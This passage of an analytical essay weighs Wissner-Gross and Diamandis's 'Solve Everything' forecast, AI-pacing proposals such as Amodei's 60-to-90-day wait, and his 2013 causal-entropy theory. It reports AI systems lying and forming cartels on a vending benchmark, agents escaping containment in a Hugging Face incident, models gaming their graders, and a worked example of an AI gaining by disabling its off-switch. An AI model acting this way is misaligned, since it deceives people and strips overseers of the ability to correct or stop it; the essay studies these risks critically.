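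Solve Everything also claims that there are roughly 18 months to set the rules, which would run from February 2026 to August 2027. It argues that technical standards, supply chains, data rights and public expectations are all hardening at once. Its main precedent is the QWERTY keyboard, a 19th-century layout that people still use. QWERTY shows that an early choice can last, but it took about two decades to become standard, so it doesn't support a window of 18 months. The panel also treated the number as approximate. Diamandis said 18 months to two years, and Blundin said he had been telling chief executives two years.

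### The first phase so far

Thirteen months of the first phase remain. The most famous result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

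The forecast did not depend on this result, because mathematics becoming a utility requires a large supply of ordinary proofs at low cost and without an expert in charge. One spectacular proof is evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve, but weaker evidence of supply. An expert was also involved. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The case also fits poorly with the theory of Targeting Systems, because the problem had a clear, checkable target and a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000, and the missing layer was a good enough model.

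The speed of the checking supports the forecast better. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, and Solve Everything predicted that formal verification would become a routine service. Its opening scene, set in 2026, went further and had proofs "priced in cents per theorem". The Innermost Loop reported in August that ten open mathematical problems had been solved at about the same time. Days later the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that language models do best when finding a proof requires a broad search that takes little effort, while people are still better at ruling out branches in a deep search. If he was right, proofs were by then plentiful for some kinds of problems but not for others.

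The result that the written forecast did need comes from physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. This is cheap expert work in bulk, and very close to what *Solve Everything* means by a solved task. But the problems were well defined and had answers to compare with. Physicists also have to choose questions and test theories against nature, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

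Coding is further behind than the timetable implies. Google DeepMind's October figures show heavy automation, but people are still involved in most code changes, so coding is not yet a utility limited only by computing power.

The Remote Labor Index may be the most important of these results, although it lies outside the first phase. The essay's larger claim, that expert attention in general is about to stop being scarce, depends on progress in freelance work, even though its forecast for 2026–2027 does not. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

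### Do checkable successes carry over?

The index is also relevant to the most obvious objection to the essay, that mathematics is a special case. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A model can practise on proofs by itself because a checker can verify each attempt, whereas a business strategy or a theory of ageing can't be checked that way, or can be checked only years later.

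The best reply to this objection is the rise in the share of freelance projects completed successfully, from 2.5% to 41.3%. No computer can check an architectural drawing or an animated advert the way Lean checks a proof, so some ability is clearly carrying over from tasks that can be checked automatically. But the agent still fell short on more than half the projects, and freelance jobs are more clearly defined than most expert work, because a client has already decided what to ask for and written the brief.

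Wissner-Gross and Diamandis would add that people can make an open-ended task checkable by building a good Targeting System. This works for some tasks. According to Ray Data Co, they acknowledge that systems may learn to pass the test without doing the job, and that people may create problems to collect the bounty for solving them. Ray Data Co says Wissner-Gross and Diamandis underestimate how quickly this happens, and adds that biology won't follow mathematics' timeline. Both criticisms seem right. The harder a goal is to measure, the more the measure leaves out, and many of the later moonshots have goals that are very hard to measure.

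### Who sets the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis also think that institutions are the main obstacle, which they call the Muddle: bureaucracy, paying for hours instead of results, and habits formed under scarcity. But they think reform can remove it on their schedule. When the podcast panel discussed a New York bill to halt new data centres, Wissner-Gross predicted that such laws would only push computing elsewhere, eventually into orbit. Competition between jurisdictions is a real pressure, and he may well be right about data centres. But competition works poorly for hospitals, because patients need care close to home.

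RDCO points out that delay is partly how large organisations manage risk. A regulator who makes an organ company wait for survival data is doing the verification that the essay's seventh layer requires. Solve Everything has a stronger case against rules that protect nobody, and its plan would be better if it gave readers a way to tell those rules from the ones that protect people.

### Who shares the gains?

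Producing something cheaply does not determine who benefits from it. *Solve Everything* calls organ waiting lists "an inventory management error". Almost 43,000 Americans received organ transplants in 2022, while roughly 105,000 were on the waiting list, according to Harvard Advanced Leadership Initiative's *The Long Haul*. Perhaps another 100,000 or more lacked the health care they needed to join the list, and a kidney transplant cost $442,500 on average in 2020. Many of these people could still go untreated even if a factory produced enough kidneys for everyone.

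To address this, Solve Everything proposes giving everyone free access to the services of solved fields, called Universal Basic Capability, along with a monthly allowance of computing power. Public dashboards would track whether the benefits are reaching everyone. The authors also acknowledge that gains may be concentrated at the top. Ismail liked the goal but said he had "no confidence" in the public sector's ability to get there from today's system of taxes, welfare and labour law.

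In one sentence of the August 16, 2026 issue of The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross reported a result that makes the problem worse. In a new economic model, firms rationally automate too much, because each firm keeps the savings from replacing a worker but shares the loss of that worker's spending with all the other firms.

Suppose ten firms can each save $10 by replacing one worker, but each lost wage reduces every firm's profit by $2. A firm that automates alone gains $8, so every firm automates. Each then saves $10 but loses $20, which leaves all ten worse off than before. A single firm can't escape this by holding back, because it would give up its own $10 saving and still lose $18 from the others' layoffs.

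In the model, as he reports it, the only solution is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their choices do to others. Here the tax would be $18 per worker replaced, enough to stop a firm from automating for a gain of $8. It would block only wasteful automation. If the machine saved $30 instead, the firm would pay the tax and automate anyway, and the ten firms together would come out $10 ahead, provided the government returned the tax money to them.

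The trap weakens if workers quickly find other jobs or if the firms sell mostly to customers elsewhere. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's best reply would be that people with free medicine and tutoring need less income, but this works only once those services exist, and by their own timetable most of them arrive years after the first layoffs. The model also complicates the choice Wissner-Gross put to Ismail in February, between enlarging the pie and redistributing it, because in the model firms left to themselves can automate until the pie shrinks. The remedy is a tax, which would have to pass the legislatures that he and Diamandis count as part of the Muddle.

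## AI risk and calls to slow down, and the contrast with his 2013 theory

Wissner-Gross ended *Welcome to 2026* (2026), the January 1 issue of his newsletter The Innermost Loop, with the claim that "the biggest risk is stopping". He didn't argue for it, but he had just reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner "now argues that technological growth minimizes existential risk", which is presumably his reason. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who runs Situational Awareness, an investment fund with large bets on AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future.

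Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell worked out the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A society that has invented engineered viruses but not good defences against them is in some danger every year until it develops those defences, and faster growth shortens that period. People also give up more for safety as they get richer, so faster growth means they start paying to reduce the danger sooner.

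Suppose present technology carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and humanity is 100 years away from technology that removes this risk. The total risk is about 9.5%. If growth is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total falls to about 4.9%.

The result changes if the danger comes from the steps themselves. Ten new generations of AI, each with a 1% chance of escaping human control, also carry a total risk of about 9.6%, but building them twice as fast doesn't lower that risk. It probably raises it, because developers have less time to study one generation before they build the next. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that acceleration can increase risk if speed itself is dangerous or if policy fails badly enough. They also assume that all technologies, including safety, speed up together. Their paper is therefore a good argument against permanent stagnation,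 but it gives little reason to oppose delaying one industry by a few months.

### Safety in his 2026 writing

*Solve Everything* also presents delay as the disaster. Announcing the essay in The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross described three scenarios: a Bright Path to abundance by 2035, a Muddle Path on which advertising and "grant theater" capture AI, and a Dark Path, "a safety incident that freezes progress entirely". He did not include a scenario in which an AI permanently escapes human control.

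The eighth chapter of *Solve Everything* covers safety along with the economy, work, distribution and geopolitics. In the prologue's scene set in 2026, an "old guard" is still holding press conferences about "AI safety guidelines" while events move ahead without it. The authors show the kind of safety they do value in the same scene, where a student has AI agents design a guidance system for clearing debris from orbit, and the agents produce a signed file proving that the code is free of bugs and "mathematically safe". Such a proof can show that the code meets its specification, but a system that steers reliably into debris could also steer into a working satellite. The proof also doesn't show what the agents would do with a different job and less supervision.

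By August 2026, Wissner-Gross was writing in The Innermost Loop that "the Singularity's new rate limiter is permission". OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after signs that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. He also repeated a report that Anthropic had trained a new model and was withholding it while AI continued building its successor. He wrote, "What is paused is the export, not the engine". This is his best point about pauses, because withholding a finished model delays whatever good it would do but does little about the risks of using it inside the lab.

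In the same issue, he comes closest to a theory of bad behaviour. He reported that 52% of Americans are more wary of AI than excited, and said they had yet to realise that "people misbehave because the world is scarce". Scarcity surely explains some theft, but rich people commit fraud too. His claim was about people, and it applies poorly to machines. In The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 30, 2026* (2026), he had reported that Claude Opus 5 came first on Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an AI runs a simulated vending business, "while lying to suppliers, forming cartels, and refusing refunds". The model was competing for a score, and making kidneys and electricity cheap would not change that.

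### His response to "Pacing the Frontier"

In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Some signers went much further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

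Wissner-Gross wrote one sentence about the statement in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 29, 2026* (2026), noting that it came days after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The next day he wrote that pacing was "suddenly in fashion". Altman was by then discussing it with the White House, and Wissner-Gross joked, "When the chief accelerationist reaches for the brake, check the speedometer." That could be mockery or a serious remark that things must be moving very fast. Neither reading shows whether he thinks the government should build the tools.

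"Stopping" is also a misleading name for what many signers want. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signer, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

### 150,000 deaths a day

Wissner-Gross made a more serious case for speed in his 2026 TEDxBoston talk. According to Recall, he pointed out that about 150,000 people die every day and presented faster development of superintelligence as a primary way to address this. If superintelligence would have saved those people, delaying it causes their deaths, and anyone who proposes a delay should explain what good it would do.

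Amodei's proposal is specific enough to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Suppose the wait pushes back every cure by the same number of days:

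- A wait of 60 days costs 150,000 × 60 = 9 million lives, or 0.11% of the 8.2 billion people alive.
- A wait of 90 days costs 150,000 × 90 = 13.5 million lives, or 0.16%.

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the wait breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points. If the total risk is 10%, removing about one-sixtieth of it is enough. If the total risk is 1%, the wait must remove between a ninth and a sixth of it, which is a lot to expect from three months. At a total risk of 0.1%, a wait of this length would not be justified even if it removed all of the risk.

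Most of the assumptions favour speed. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrives, although factories, hospitals and trials of new treatments would still take time. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to between 0.011 and 0.016 points. The calculation also counts every death equally. Since most people who die are old, this exaggerates the harm of waiting, unless the cures would have given them very long lives.

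Two other assumptions favour waiting. The first is that the wait improves safety. If a less careful rival uses the three months to catch up, lives are lost with no gain in safety, which is why Amodei wants legislation. The second is that the wait happens only once. His rule would apply again whenever a much stronger model came along. Over four 90-day waits, 54 million people would die, and the break-even point would rise to about 0.66 percentage points.

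If future generations count, they matter more than all of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then justify delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead considered only people already alive, as Wissner-Gross's argument does. Since all of them will die without some great medical advance, he found that even high risks of catastrophe can be worth taking. But in many of his models the best course was to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The paper could therefore support both Wissner-Gross's urgency and something like Amodei's short wait.

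According to Recall's summary of the talk, Wissner-Gross suggested that human superintelligence could pose an existential threat to other intelligent life in the galaxy, and that aliens who know about Earth might make contact within ten years to protect themselves. If superintelligence could endanger distant civilisations, it seems odd to leave out the risk to humans.

### The case that speed is the danger

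In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The cartels in the vending test are a mild example. A takeover need not mean extinction, so his warning can't be used directly in the calculation above. But if even a tenth of that "high" risk is a risk of extinction, Amodei's wait could easily do more good than harm.

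More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, set out the broader case in a September 2026 paper. They think AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They warn that checks on power could weaken and that people could lose control of AI, which could at worst lead to human extinction. They also expect cures to arrive years sooner.

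Wissner-Gross could accept nearly all of that forecast. He and the researchers disagree about how to respond to it, and his belief in great speed weakens his case. If an intelligence explosion squeezes years of progress into months, then 90 days beforehand may be a large part of the time anyone has to find out that a model is untrustworthy. The researchers' warning also has weaknesses. The paper's dates rest on extrapolations it describes as tentative, and a rising share of automated work doesn't show that the systems doing it would seize control. The main example of AI exceeding its limits is the Hugging Face incident, which involved about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents and was a serious failure of containment, though far short of a takeover.

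Pachocki made the narrower, more defensible claim that no lab has solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called it "lazy thinking" to portray superintelligence as inevitable, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wissner-Gross had written in February that superintelligence is "no longer a question of if but of where we point it", which assumes that people will be able to direct it.

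### What the 2013 theory implies about control

His early work gives little reason to assume so. In the 2013 TEDx talk, transcribed by Amara, he said that science fiction may have had the robot uprising "in reverse". In the usual story, machines become intelligent and then try to take over, but he suggested that the urge to take control comes before the intelligence.

He applied this to containment himself, telling io9 that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed" and that one could define AGI as the result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. In an early version of his balancing simulation, an agent on a pogo stick found a pattern of jumps that broke the simulation. He compared this, "in some mathematical sense", to an AI breaking out of its box. Asked whether such an AI would be friendly, he said there was no universal answer yet. He expected machines to cooperate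 where cooperation opened up more futures, but he thought trading algorithms had already become somewhat indifferent to the human economy.

Suppose a machine has 20 equally likely futures while people can switch it off, and 30 if it disables the switch. Since ln 20 ≈ 3.00 and ln 30 ≈ 3.40, the force in Wissner-Gross's formula points towards disabling the switch, without any malice. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a broad class of simple decision problems, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means staying switched on. They treated this as a reason for concern. The escape in the Hugging Face incident resembles what Wissner-Gross predicted in 2013, but their result suggests caution about counting it as support for his theory, since a model pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to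 escape.

He was more hopeful two years later. In *Engines Of Freedom*, a short 2015 essay published by Edge, he argued that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent", because destruction is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom. But this depends on whose freedom is counted. A machine that counts only its own futures may gain by getting rid of people who can switch it off, even if that is irreversible for them. The 2013 paper counts paths for the whole system, which would include people's futures but also the possible movements of every object. Wrecking a building could then raise the count, because loose rubble can move in more ways than the intact building could.

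Wissner-Gross seems to have seen the difficulty, because he suggested that, for safety, designers should consider making machines maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own. He thought this would reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as a side effect. It would give a machine a good reason not to kill people, because death removes all their options. But Asimov's robots must also obey orders, and some orders, such as a request for help signing a 30-year mortgage, would reduce a person's options. The proposal also gives the machine the goal of protecting human freedom, although the theory's great attraction was that intelligence needed no goal.

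He also argued that selfish machines would have a reason to treat people well, because doing so could rationally raise their estimate of the chance that minds above them would treat them well. This argument works only if a machine regards its own kindness as evidence about those minds, and a machine might not do so.

He was also more open to regulation in the essay than he is in the newsletter. He thought the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast might one day become a way to cut AIs off from the outside world. Reporting rules for large traders might turn into licences for advanced AI, and "progressive 'intelligence taxes'" could narrow the gap between people and machines. These were partly predictions, and some look accurate. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body to certify frontier models, similar to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, according to The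 Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 14, 2026* (2026).

His long-term answer to the problem of control may be for people to merge with the machines. The 2015 essay ends with the prospect of such a merger as economic decisions become too fast for human reflexes. In the 2026 talk he expected most intelligence in the solar system to come from uploaded human brains within 100 to 150 years. But Christiano's warning concerns the next three years, when almost no one will have merged with a machine or been uploaded.

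### Options for people

Applied to humanity, the theory supports a short pause better than it supports speed. Extinction leaves only one possible future, which gives the formula's lowest value, ln 1 = 0, while a lab that pauses for 90 days can resume afterward. Wissner-Gross doesn't draw this conclusion, and he could fairly reply that the delay is permanent for anyone who dies during it. A pause that became a ban would also close off futures. But he calls destruction unintelligent because it is hard to undo, and that reason applies much more strongly to losing control of a superintelligence than to a delay.

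Abundance looks like the same idea applied to people. He made part of this connection himself in 2015, when he wrote that wealth is "arguably just a measure of freedom". The rest is an inference that cheap medicine, energy and advice would leave each person with more possible lives. Under the formula, sharing options evenly also creates more joint futures. Two people with 8 options each have 8 × 8 = 64 joint futures, but if one has 15 options and the other has 1, they have only 15, although the total number of options is still 16. That would be a decent argument for Universal Basic Capability, the essay's plan for free access to solved services. But the formula wouldn't explain why a patient with kidney failure wants a kidney in particular, just as it doesn't explain why the apes prefer grapes.

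His evidence since 2025 depends much less on the theory. Falling token prices, benchmark scores and data centre budgets would support his claims equally well without the formula. He has also given a different account of where machine intelligence comes from. According to Recall, he told the 2026 audience that the basic mechanism for creating superintelligence is the compression of general human knowledge. The two accounts can be connected, since an agent has to predict its futures before it can keep them open, and compressing data well requires predicting it. But the disks and carts of 2013 had no data to learn from, whereas a language model learns from an enormous record of human writing.

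His current programme resembles his 2016 Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, more than his 2013 theory. In the essay, he looked at six famous advances in AI, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. At the time of each advance, the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old, but the key dataset was less than three years old. He concluded that data had probably been the bottleneck. Six hand-picked cases can't settle that, and hardware also got faster over the same years. Still, his advice to build the dataset and the benchmark and let researchers compete is close to what he and Diamandis now call a Targeting System.

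He added in passing that making datasets friendly might be a simpler route to friendly AI than making algorithms friendly. Good examples shape how a language model behaves, but they help less with Christiano's problem, in which the model has seen plenty of good examples and has also learned that fooling the grader earns a higher score.
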